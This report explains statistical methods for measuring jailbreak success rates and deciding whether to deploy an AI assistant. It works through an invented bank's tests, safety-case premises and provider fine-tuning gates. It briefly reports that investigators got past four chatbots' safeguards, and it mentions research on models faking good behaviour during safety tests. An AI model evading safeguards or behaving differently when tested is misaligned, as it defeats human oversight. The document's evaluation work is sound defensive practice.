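A test can also measure the wrong thing. The goals may be easier than the requests that real attackers make, or the judge may count failed attempts as successes. Testing more goals doesn't correct such a mistake, because it affects them all. If the bank tested 2,000 goals and its judge reported 140 violations, the rate would still be 7%, but the 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible true rates, would narrow from 4.2%–11.4% to 6.0%–8.2%. If the true rate were 2.4% and the judge's mistakes made up the rest, the larger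 test would make the bank more confident in a wrong figure. Chouldechova and colleagues are mostly concerned with such mistakes, which confidence intervals don't show.

The methods for handling random error are decades old, but AI evaluators have been slow to use them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out the basic formulas for language model evaluations. NIST announced a draft guide to automated benchmark tests in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026, and followed it with a report on statistical models in February. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from a network of nine countries and the European Union, advises outside evaluators to check that a test has enough items to detect the differences they care about. It doesn't cover adversarial testing or the interpretation of results, so jailbreak testers have to adapt advice written mainly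 for tests of ability.

### The interval around 14 violations in 200

The Wilson interval is a good choice for a success rate. If $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of goals and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 14 violations in 200, this gives an interval of 4.2% to 11.4%, which contains every true rate at which 14 violations would be unsurprising. A true rate of 4.2% would produce about 8 violations on average, and 14 would be near the top of the range that chance usually produces. A true rate of 11.4% would produce about 23 on average, and 14 would be near the bottom of the range.

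The 95% means that if the bank repeated the test many times with fresh goals, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. A Bayesian interval has a more natural interpretation, that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it, but it requires an assumption about how plausible each rate was before the test. If the bank assumes all rates were equally plausible, the Bayesian interval is also 4.2% to 11.4%.

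Miller uses a simpler formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, which gives 3.5% to 10.5%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that this formula is unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In simulations with 100 questions, its "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When a test finds no violations, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the rate were certainly zero. This is a serious fault in jailbreak tests, where the operator hopes for a result near zero. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

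Testers should also decide whether the rate describes only the goals they tested or the wider population of similar goals. NIST's *New Report* makes the same distinction for test questions. The Wilson interval is for the wider population, and it assumes that the goals resemble a random sample from it. The invented bank's testers chose their goals by hand, so the real uncertainty in the bank's rate is probably greater than the interval suggests.

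Smaller groups of goals have wider intervals. Seven violations in the bank's 100 general harms would also give a rate of 7%, but with an interval of 3.4% to 13.7%. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many goals.

### No violations in 200 tests

Suppose the invented bank fixes its assistant, tests it on 200 new goals and finds no violations, and a manager concludes that the system is safe.

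A clean result doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If it were 1%, the bank would still have a 13% chance of finding no violations in 200 independent tests. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on medical trials, gives the upper limit for such results. The limit $u$ is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-u)^n = 0.05, \qquad u = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

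For 200 tests, $u$ is about 1.5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives an easy approximation, the "rule of three", which divides three by the number of tests. The table shows how many violation-free tests the bank would need to support stronger claims at 95% confidence.

| Claim about the true rate | Independent tests needed |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | 59 |
| Under 1% | 299 |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 |
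| Under 0.01% | 29,956 |

A single violation would raise the requirement for "under 0.1%" from about 3,000 tests to about 4,700.

The Wilson formula gives a higher limit for a clean result, $z^2/(n+z^2)$, or 1.9% for 200 tests, because a two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, whereas the 1.5% limit puts the whole 5% at the upper end. Testers can use either limit if they choose it beforehand and say which they used.

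The count $n$ should include only tests that could produce the error being measured. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software for AI agents, reports an upper limit of 1.8% on how often a checker accepted defective items. An earlier version reported 1.4% because it also counted 62 sound items, which a checker can't wrongly accept. The invented bank would make the same mistake if it counted its 200 permitted look-alikes as tests for violations.

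Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change somebody's mind. Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, compares two possible violation rates, $p_{\text{high}}$ and $p_{\text{low}}$. The odds in favour of the higher rate should be multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1-p_{\text{high}}}{1-p_{\text{low}}}\right)^n$$

A run of 200 clean tests is useful evidence about fairly common failures but almost useless for rare ones. Suppose the bank's manager initially thinks that failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely. After the 200 clean tests, the probability of the higher rate should fall from 50% to 27%. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability of the higher rate should fall only to about 48%.

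The limit also covers only attacks like those in the sample. Three thousand clean tests with single messages in English would set no limit on the success of long conversations in Polish, or of a jailbreak published next month. Attackers also look for an attack that works and use it repeatedly, rather than choosing at random from the testers' collection. For medical trials, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm as well as how many patients they studied. The same question applies to the judge. If it finds only 60% of violations, the 1.5% limit rises to 2.5%.

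Kaur shows that a single attack can also provide a lot of evidence if it nearly always succeeds on weak systems and rarely on sound ones. If the success rates were 90% and 10%, one failed attack would be as informative as about 4,400 clean requests in the comparison between 0.1% and 0.05%. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and nobody knows the real rates for most attacks. The invented bank could at least try its strongest attack on the unguarded model, which it knows to be weak. If the attack failed there too, its failure against the guarded assistant would be little evidence that the assistant is sound.

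### Ten attempts at one goal

The bank can't reach 3,000 independent tests by making 15 attempts at each of 200 goals. Attempts at the same goal tend to have the same result, so each repeat adds less information than an attempt at a new goal.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent each of 876 harmful requests 20 times to Llama 3.1 8B at four temperature settings. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For 68% of the requests, all 20 answers got the same label. Refusals made up 83.1% of all answers. If each answer had independently had an 83.1% chance of being a refusal, fewer than 3% of the requests would have drawn 20 refusals.

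Miller splits the random error in an average success rate into two parts. Some goals are harder than others, and the same goal may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. With $N$ goals and $K$ attempts at each, the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(V_{\text{between}}+\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K}\right)}$$

$V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance in success rates between goals, and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance between attempts at the same goal. Extra attempts reduce only the second term.

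In the earlier invented case, 10 of the bank's goals succeed half the time, 90 succeed 10% of the time and 100 never do. The average success rate per attempt is 7%, $V_{\text{between}}$ is 0.0121 and $V_{\text{within}}$ is 0.053. The table compares the correct standard error with the one the testers would get by treating every attempt as independent.

| Attempts per goal | Correct standard error | Treating attempts as independent |
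|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 points | 1.80 points |
| 10 | 0.93 points | 0.57 points |
| 50 | 0.81 points | 0.26 points |

With ten attempts per goal, the bank's 2,000 attempts are about as informative as 750 independent ones. The standard error can't fall below 0.78 points unless the bank adds goals, however many attempts it makes on each one.

To calculate the error by goal, testers average the attempts at each goal and divide the standard deviation of the 200 averages by $\sqrt{200}$. They can also use a bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing results. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) recommends drawing inputs at random, with replacement, and keeping all the runs of each input together. The rate is recalculated for each new sample, and the middle 95% of these rates forms the interval. Bowyer and colleagues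 found bootstrap intervals too narrow for small tests. A bootstrap of a clean result gives an interval of zero width, because every new sample is clean too.

The any-of-K rate is simpler because each goal produces one verdict. In the same invented case, at least one of ten attempts succeeds on about 68 of the 200 goals, or 34%. The Wilson interval with $n=200$ is 27.8% to 40.8%. Using the number of attempts, $n=2{,}000$, would give a falsely precise interval of 32.0% to 36.1%.

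Different goals can also be related. The bank wrote ten goals for each of ten rules, and a filter that misses one refund request may miss most of the others. Miller calls such groups clusters. In a reading test with several questions on each passage, allowing for clusters made the standard error three times as large. It seems to be common to ignore these relationships. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the bank cares only about these ten rules, it can report on each separately. If they stand in for 50 others, ten rules are too small a sample for a precise estimate.

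### Comparing the original and fine-tuned models

The invented bank's unguarded tests produced 12 violations on the original model and 46 on the fine-tuned one. The table sorts the 200 goals by both results.

| | Original model violates | Original model complies with policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuned model violates** | 8 | 38 |
| **Fine-tuned model complies with policy** | 4 | 150 |

McNemar's test uses only the 42 goals on which the models differ. If fine-tuning had made no overall difference, each of these goals would be equally likely to succeed only on the original model or only on the fine-tuned one, as in a coin toss. The actual split is 38 to 4. With $b=38$ and $c=4$, the test statistic is

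$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{34^2}{42}=27.5$$

If there were no real difference, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The exact version of the test uses the coin-toss probabilities directly and gives a p-value of about one in 18 million. This is the probability of a split at least this uneven if there were no real difference.

Here the two percentages, 6% and 23%, already leave little doubt. The test adds more when the difference is smaller. With guardrails on, the original model has 5 violations and the fine-tuned model has 14. Whether chance could explain that difference depends on how many goals the two sets share:

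| Goals violated by both | Only fine-tuned | Only original | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 0.035 |
| 0 | 14 | 5 | 0.064 |

At the usual 0.05 threshold, the first two results are statistically significant and the third is not, although the percentages are 2.5% and 7% in all three. The bank therefore has to keep the verdict for each goal as well as the totals.

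Some differences between two tests are noise. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran the same version of Llama-3.1-8B twice on about 25,000 questions with the same command, and 1.3% of the scores changed. McNemar's test allows for this because random changes should go in both directions about equally often. Kübler and colleagues test only for deterioration, which halves the p-value when the new model does worse. The bank could do the same if it decided to do so before seeing the results.

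A p-value does not measure the size of a difference. The bank should also report that fine-tuning raised the rate by 17 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 23 points. The interval uses the standard error of the paired difference:

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=3.0\text{ points}$$

When testers make several attempts per goal, they should still count each goal as one pair. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) applied McNemar's test to 500 pairs of runs from 100 tasks. Because the five pairs from each task aren't independent, the paper also reports how many whole tasks improved or got worse.

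The same reasoning helps in planning a test. If two systems give different verdicts on about one goal in ten, 200 goals give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about six points. Detecting a three-point difference with the same chance would take nearly 900 goals. Kübler and colleagues suggest saving effort by dropping questions whose answers are unlikely to change. In one large benchmark, they removed almost half the questions and still caught 86% to 89% of the changes that compression caused. This method is poorly suited to a safety test because the missed changes could include new violations, which are the most important ones to find.

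### Many categories at once

The bank will want to know which of its ten rules fine-tuning weakened. If it tests each rule at the 0.05 level and nothing has really changed, it could have up to a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. With 44 categories, as in SORRY-Bench, the chance could be about 90%.

Holm's method keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%. The testers sort their $m$ p-values and compare the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on. They stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

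*PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how models adapt to a user's state, found 6 safety failures in 72 cases with one set-up and 1 with the ordinary set-up. The p-value rose from 0.116 to 0.579 after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. *PresenceBench* rightly doesn't claim that the first set-up is less safe. The result doesn't show that the two are equally safe either, since the interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points.

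Small categories make it easy to miss real problems. With ten goals per rule and Holm's correction for ten rules, even the rule with the strongest result would need at least nine goals that succeed only on the fine-tuned model, and none that succeed only on the original, to show a significant change. The bank could test for any change across all the rules together, then treat the rules with the worst results as leads and write more goals for them. Kübler and colleagues test the largest drop by simulating how large the worst result would usually be by chance. Their test works best when only one category has deteriorated, while pooling the categories works best when most of them have.

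These corrections matter when the bank claims that one category is worse than another or has changed. The bank needs to fix any confirmed violation, whatever the p-value for that category. For example, it needs to fix the assistant if it reveals how the bank identifies suspicious payments.

### Training runs and the best checkpoint

The 38-to-4 result applies only to the two checkpoints tested. The bank's training recipe might weaken refusals by a different amount next time, since results can vary widely with the random seed, as Fraser and colleagues found. To judge the recipe, the bank has to treat each training run as one observation, because testing one checkpoint on thousands more goals would not measure the variation between runs. Suppose five runs with different seeds produce rates of 18%, 21%, 23%, 25% and 28% on the same 200 goals. The average is 23%, and a 95% interval based on the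 variation between runs is about 18% to 28%.

If the bank trains several checkpoints and picks the one with the lowest measured rate, that rate will tend to understate the checkpoint's true rate. Suppose five checkpoints all have a true rate of 7% and their random errors are independent. The best of them would show about 10 violations in 200 on average, or 5%, and the bank would report an improvement that came entirely from choosing the luckiest result. In practice the bias would probably be smaller, because checkpoints tested on the same goals tend to do well or badly together.

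As with attack variants, the bank should make its choice on the development set and keep the 200 final goals for the winner. If the testers have already used the final goals to choose, they need new goals to measure the winner's rate. They also need new goals if the bank keeps adjusting its filters and repeating the final test until the result looks acceptable.

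## Using the results to decide on deployment

Before testing began, the invented bank's managers decided to launch the assistant only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its attack success rate (ASR) was under 5%. Setting the rule early makes it harder to change to suit the results. A 5% ASR is not safe in itself, because the harm also depends on how serious each violation is, how many people try, what they could have got elsewhere, and how soon the bank would notice.

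### What a success rate leaves out

Suppose that four kinds of attack on the bank all succeed 10% of the time. The other figures in the table are invented too.

| Violation | Attempts a year | Added loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a phishing message | 500 | £10 | £500 |
| Promising an unauthorised refund | 1,000 | £50 | £5,000 |
| Recommending a named fund | 2,000 | £200 | £40,000 |
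| Revealing how the bank identifies suspicious payments | 20 | £100,000 | £200,000 |

The last column comes from

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{attempts} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{added loss per success}$$

The expected losses differ by a factor of 400, although the ASR is the same in every row. If the bank had ten times as many customers and attempts grew in proportion, every expected loss would be ten times as large, but the ASR would not change.

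The phishing message has a low added loss because a fraudster can get a similar one elsewhere, such as from the open-weight model that the bank started with. The payment checks are a secret that only the bank can leak. A tester who ranked violations by how alarming they sound would probably rank phishing higher.

The number of attempts depends partly on how fast the bank reacts. If customers share a working jailbreak and use it 20 times a day, the bank suffers 40 violations if it stops the attack in two days and 600 if it takes a month. Companies that use hosted models get some help from the provider. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, warns organisations that repeatedly send high-risk ones, and cuts off their access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. It can also block a single end user if the organisation sends an identifier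 for each one. These blocks currently concern suspicious biological or chemical activity, so they would not catch an unauthorised refund promise. The invented bank runs its own model, so it has to do all its own monitoring.

A launch rule can account for severity by weighting the violations, but the choice of weights can decide the result. Suppose a new checkpoint removes ten low-severity violations and adds one high-severity violation. With weights of 1 for low and 25 for high, its score gets worse by 15 points. With weights of 1 and 9, it improves by one point. Separate limits are easier to defend. The bank could keep its 5% rule for violations of every kind and, before the next test, add a rule that any confirmed high-severity violation stops the launch until it is fixed.

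### Five principles for evaluating safeguards

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published a procedure for getting from test results to a decision. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* is written for the developers of the most capable models, but the bank could follow the same five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against whom, and under what assumptions. "Customers may not obtain investment advice" is a rule for customers. The matching requirement is that the safeguards must prevent a persistent customer with ten attempts from obtaining it.

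2. List the safeguards. The institute distinguishes those that stop a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, those that keep attackers away from the system altogether, and those that keep the other safeguards working over time. The bank has filters and a login. It may find that it has nothing of the last kind, such as a person whose job is to update the filters.

3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are good enough. This can include attacks by human testers, fixed test sets and automated attacks. The institute wants outsiders either to collect some of the evidence or to assess what the developer has collected.

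4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were adequate at launch.

5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them. The institute recommends showing this justification to outside reviewers and publishing a version of it, with redactions if necessary.

A bank that ran a good test but had no plan for the following year would fail at the last step. The principles don't specify how much evidence is enough, a gap the institute tried to fill in its next piece of work.

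### A safety case, premise by premise

A safety case is, in the words of a UK Ministry of Defence standard quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for a hypothetical developer whose model could help somebody cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. Several of them work at the institute. Slightly condensed, the argument runs:

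1. The assistant could add serious risk only by helping novices along one known route to harm.
2. The harmful requests in the test represent what those novices would ask.
3. The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in deployment.
4. The testers are more skilled than the novices, and at least as well equipped and motivated.
5. The model behaves in the test as it will in deployment.
6. The developer has not overestimated how much time account bans cost an attacker.
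7. The calculation that turns the test results into risk does not underestimate the risk, now or over the next month, even if the safeguards suddenly fail.
8. The risk calculated for the next month is below a threshold $T$.
9. The developer will correct the problem within a month of seeing the risk rise towards $T$.
10. The safeguards will stay in place.
11. So the assistant will not add more risk than $T$.

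$T$ is an amount of expected harm, such as deaths or financial damage per year. A novice is somebody with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

The developer supports some premises with the design of the test. It hires testers with a record of evading safeguards, pays them large sums for success, and makes sure they own no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass. Other premises, including the claim that the test requests are representative, rest only on expert opinion.

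### From attacker effort to risk

Each tester works through the harmful requests in any order, and the developer records how many the tester has completed after each hour spent evading the safeguards. A response can earn partial credit, from 0 for no help to 1 for as much help as the model would give without safeguards.

Account bans would interrupt this work, so the developer doesn't enforce them. It tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds the time needed to get another one, which a separate team has measured.

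Clymer and colleagues then calculate the yearly risk in three situations: with no assistant, with an unguarded assistant, and with a guarded one. In each case

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the number of serious attempts per year, $D$ is the damage from a successful one, $p(t)$ is the chance of success for somebody who spends time $t$, and $f(t)$ describes how long attackers are willing to persist. The guarded assistant's added risk, or uplift, is its $R$ minus the $R$ with no assistant.

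The safeguards enter the calculation as a delay:

$$p_{\text{guarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{unguarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the number of requests completed, $Q$ is the number a novice would make per day with an unguarded assistant, and $E(r)$ is the extra time spent evading safeguards to complete them. An attacker facing safeguards makes the same progress as one using an unguarded assistant, but takes longer.

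The next example is also invented. In it, evading the safeguards takes as long as the useful work, so an attacker who spends 60 days makes 30 days' progress. An attacker facing no safeguards has a 2% chance of success after 15 days. The last three columns show the chance of success.

| Days the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | No assistant | Unguarded | Guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
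| 60 | 30% | 1% | 10% | 5% |
| 120 | 10% | 4% | 20% | 10% |
| Weighted average | | 0.7% | 8% | 3.7% |

With ten attempts a year and £1 million of damage per success, the yearly risk is £70,000 with no assistant, £800,000 with an unguarded one and £370,000 with a guarded one. The guarded assistant therefore adds £300,000 to the yearly risk. If $T$ were £100,000, the developer could not release it, even though the safeguards remove more than half of the added risk.

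This calculation doesn't use the ASR. Safeguards that every tester eventually beats can still be good enough if beating them takes longer than most attackers will persist. The time needed to beat them is therefore a better measure than the ASR for systems that always fail in the end, like those in Davies's talk.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate a sudden failure, in which somebody publishes a universal jailbreak and the guarded assistant becomes as useful to attackers as an unguarded one. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to pass $T$, because attackers still need time to carry out their plans, so a developer who reacts within one month would be fast enough. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary, and a month would be far too slow if a jailbreak let somebody cause large-scale harm within days.

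### The weakest premises

The seventh premise, that the calculation does not underestimate the risk, seems the weakest. Experts have to guess how many people will make a serious attempt, how long they will persist and how much damage they would do. In the example, if there were 30 attempts a year instead of 10, the added risk would rise from £300,000 to £900,000, and red teaming would not reveal the mistake.

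The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent and that their number is fixed. A published jailbreak violates both assumptions, because it helps many attackers at once and may attract people who would not otherwise have tried. The simulation of a sudden failure still assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people make attempts. Another assumption is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, which ignores anyone who makes an attempt only because the assistant makes it look possible.

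Clymer and colleagues acknowledge much of this, calling the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They say that some of its assumptions are false but that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. This helps, but if every value is cautious, the model may produce false alarms, and people will start to ignore it. It may be most useful for showing which guess affects the result most, so that somebody can look for better evidence.

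Two other premises deserve more doubt than the paper gives them. It argues that the safeguards will stay in place because no outsider seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them. In an ordinary company, a manager is more likely to weaken them by loosening a filter after complaints. The claim that the model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment rests partly on research from 2024 suggesting that models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. A developer today would need evidence about its own current model.

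The premise about the testers is in better shape, because an outsider can check their records and how the developer paid them.

### What carries over to an ordinary company

The hypothetical bank can use the same form of argument. Writing out the premises would show, for example, that its 7% result does not measure how soon staff would notice an attack. The bank can also test account lockouts separately and name the person authorized to switch off the assistant.

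The arithmetic transfers less well because it suits harms that take weeks of work and many requests, which gives the developer time to react. An unauthorised refund promise takes one conversation, and a leaked secret can't be made secret again. The bank has to rely on preventing such fast harms, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem.

The bank can sometimes prevent a harm by removing the model's ability to cause it. In an inability argument, a developer argues that a model lacks the skill or knowledge to do serious damage even without safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* lists this as an alternative to relying on safeguards. The bank can't make this argument for most general harms, because its model came with broad knowledge, but it can for its own secrets. If staff delete every description of the suspicious-payment checks from the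 training transcripts and the system prompt, the assistant can only guess at them. That is much stronger protection than a filter, and it would remove the most expensive row from the loss table.

### Two automatic gates for tuned models

Companies that fine-tune a hosted model may be subject to the provider's deployment rule, because some providers test each tuned model and refuse to deploy it if it does badly.

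OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a check covering 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm instructions, illicit acts and sensitive data. If the failures in any category exceed its set threshold, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories were responsible. It also advises customers to run their own evaluations.

Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, runs safety checks before and after fine-tuning. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, the service first scans the training data for the four kinds of harm that its default filters cover. After training, it simulates conversations with the tuned model and checks them for the same harms. If the model fails, the service shows a message naming the categories, but it stores only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable". Customers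 can't change the thresholds, even if they have changed their content filters. However, AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that customers can request adjustments through a form, so anyone who depends on this may want to confirm it with Microsoft.

Both gates are useful as a minimum. They would probably stop a model whose refusals had collapsed, and they cost the customer almost no effort. But they leave most of the bank's questions unanswered:

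- They apply the provider's policies. OpenAI has a category called "advice", but it covers advice that breaks OpenAI's rules. A model that recommends the bank's funds all day could pass both gates.
- They test the tuned model, without the customer's own system prompt and filters around it.
- They don't measure false blocks, so a model that refuses every customer could pass.
- A verdict without a rate doesn't show whether the model passed easily or narrowly, or which of two checkpoints is safer. Neither company's page gives the thresholds.

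Microsoft sells a separate service that comes closer to the bank's guarded test, though it still tests for general harms. Its *safety evaluations transparency note* describes a tuned GPT-4o model that attacks the customer's finished application. A second GPT-4o model labels the results, in some categories on a scale from "very low" to "high" risk.

A block can also be a mistake. In *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, several customers describe jobs that finished training and then failed the safety check because of an internal error. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer describes retraining on data that had passed before, with the same seed and settings, and getting a model that failed. A reply mentions an update by OpenAI to fix the problem. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure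 AI*, Ayala (2025) reported that Azure's data scan had rejected violent examples that a classifier needed to learn its task. These individual complaints don't show how common such errors are, but they are a reason to find out why a model failed before retraining it.

OpenAI will soon have few models left to put through its gate because it is ending fine-tuning. It closed fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI scheduled tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano for removal on 23 October 2026, and the last day for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini is 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). OpenAI also planned to close its Evals platform, which customers could use for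 their own tests, on 30 November. Microsoft, by contrast, is letting existing users continue to train GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on its Foundry service, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026).

None of this applies to the invented bank, whose launch only its own managers can block.

### The bank's decision

The managers meant their 5% limit to apply to the one-shot rate with guardrails on. An any-of-ten rate would be higher, so applying the same limit to it would be much stricter.

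The judge counted 14 violations in 200 goals. The table shows three ways to read that result.

| Reading | Rate | Upper end of interval |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's verdicts as they stand | 7% | 11.4% |
| Corrected with the judge's measured error rates | 2.4% | 7.5% |
| The same, if half the responses are block messages that the judge never misreads | 5.3% | 10.5% |

All three fail. The true upper ends of the corrected rates are higher still, because the judge's error rates are estimates too.

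The managers chose a rule that requires evidence that the assistant's true rate is below 5%, and 200 goals scored by a fallible judge do not provide enough. This is so even though one of the corrected rates, 2.4%, is well under 5% and the assistant may be that good.

The quickest next step is to read the 14 flagged answers, which would take two people less than half an hour at two minutes per answer. With 200 goals, the rule allows at most three violations, because three give an upper end of 4.3% and four give 5.03%. If the readers confirm four or more, the assistant has failed, whatever the other 186 responses contain. If they confirm three or fewer, somebody has to read the rest before the bank can launch, because the judge may have missed some violations. If 100 of those are identical block messages, that leaves 86 responses, or about three hours' work.

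The assistant will probably also fail this check. The judge's error rates imply that about four of the 14 are real violations, or nine or ten if half the responses are block messages. Reading them is still worthwhile because it shows which rules the assistant breaks and how badly.

The bank then has three options.

**Holding** the launch costs only time, but it repairs nothing. It makes sense for the day or two that the reading takes.

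**A limited release** reduces the number of attempts but not their success rate, so it doesn't satisfy the rule. If the bank admitted 2% of its customers, it could expect roughly 2% of the losses from refund promises and fund recommendations. That estimate doesn't hold for the payment checks, because a fraudster might make a special effort to get access and needs to succeed only once. A safer version would be open only to staff, contain no secrets, and pass every question about investments to a human adviser. That would be a different system with a different system prompt, so it would need its own short test and its own rule.

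**Retraining** addresses a cause of the problem, since fine-tuning raised the unguarded count from 12 violations to 46. Adding safety examples to the training data might restore many refusals, but it would probably not be enough by itself. The original model had 5 violations behind the same guardrails, which gives an upper end of 5.7%. Even retraining that undid all the damage could therefore leave the assistant over the limit, unless several of those 5 are also the judge's mistakes.

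The bank should therefore postpone the public launch and read the 14 answers. If those answers confirm the failure, it should retrain the model, improve the filters for the rules that failed, and offer the staff version in the meantime.

The bank should also plan a larger test. Even with a perfect judge, an assistant with a true violation rate of 2% would pass a 200-goal test only 43% of the time, because it would often exceed the limit of three violations by chance. With 400 goals, the rule allows 11 violations, and the same assistant would pass about 89% of the time. The extra 200 goals may cost the bank less than rejecting a good assistant.

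### When to test again

The decision covers the system that the bank tested. The table lists the changes that should reopen it.

| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| New checkpoint, including a merged or compressed one | All goals and look-alikes, with guardrails off and on |
| New system prompt | The same |
| New guardrail version or threshold | A replay of saved attacks, then the live guarded test and the look-alikes |
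| Newly published attack | That attack on all goals, against the live system |
| New function, such as issuing refunds | New goals for the function, then the live guarded test |
| New judge model | A fresh hand-checked sample, before anyone compares new rates with old ones |

Small edits cause the most trouble in practice because people don't think of them as creating a new system. A one-line addition to the system prompt may not justify a week of testing. The bank could instead run a fixed set of 50 development goals after each edit, and do the full test if the number of successful attacks rises noticeably. A set of that size would reveal a collapse in the safeguards but would miss a small change.

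A company that rents its model has to replace it when the provider retires it, and the replacement needs a full test. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but previews may get only two weeks. The news site KBY Technologies counted 29 models due to leave Microsoft's service in under two months, 20 of them with no replacement listed (*Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027*, 2026). Customers using those 20 have to choose a replacement themselves and then test it.

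New attacks can appear at any time, so the bank also needs to test on a schedule. Clymer and colleagues go further and recommend testing continuously, perhaps by paying outsiders for each jailbreak they report. A bank might manage a small monthly test that includes jailbreaks published since the last one. Before launch, it should decide what result would make it restrict the assistant and who can do so, including at weekends.

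## What the test report should contain

The invented bank's results will reach people who had no part in the test, such as board members, auditors and whoever maintains the assistant next year. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking of an AI safety evaluation, as of any scientific experiment, what it measured and what claims that supports. A test report should let its readers answer both questions.

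### Four kinds of claim

A jailbreak test can support four kinds of claim, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Example from the invented bank | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A violation is possible | A customer can get the assistant to recommend a named fund | One delivered response that a qualified person has confirmed, saved with the date and the exact system |
| Violations happen at a certain rate | One attempt per goal reaches 7% of goals | Goals that represent a stated population, a fixed attempt budget, a judge with known error rates, and an interval |
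| One configuration is safer than another | Fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals | The same goals, budget and settings for both, the result for each goal, and the judge's error rates on each configuration |
| The rate is below a limit | Fewer than 5% of goals succeed | Enough tests to bring the upper end of the interval under the limit, attacks at least as strong as those expected, and a judge that misses few violations |

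The bank has good evidence that fine-tuning weakened the model. Its evidence for a rate of 7% is weaker, because the interval is wide, and it can't claim a rate below 5%. It also can't be certain yet that the guarded assistant breaks any rules, because nobody has read the 14 answers the judge flagged.

### What GAO's covert tests showed

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It randomly assigned two to a bomb scenario and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), all four gave information that could help somebody plan an attack. Each platform's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing or suspending the account, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. They spent less than 12 hours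 on each platform.

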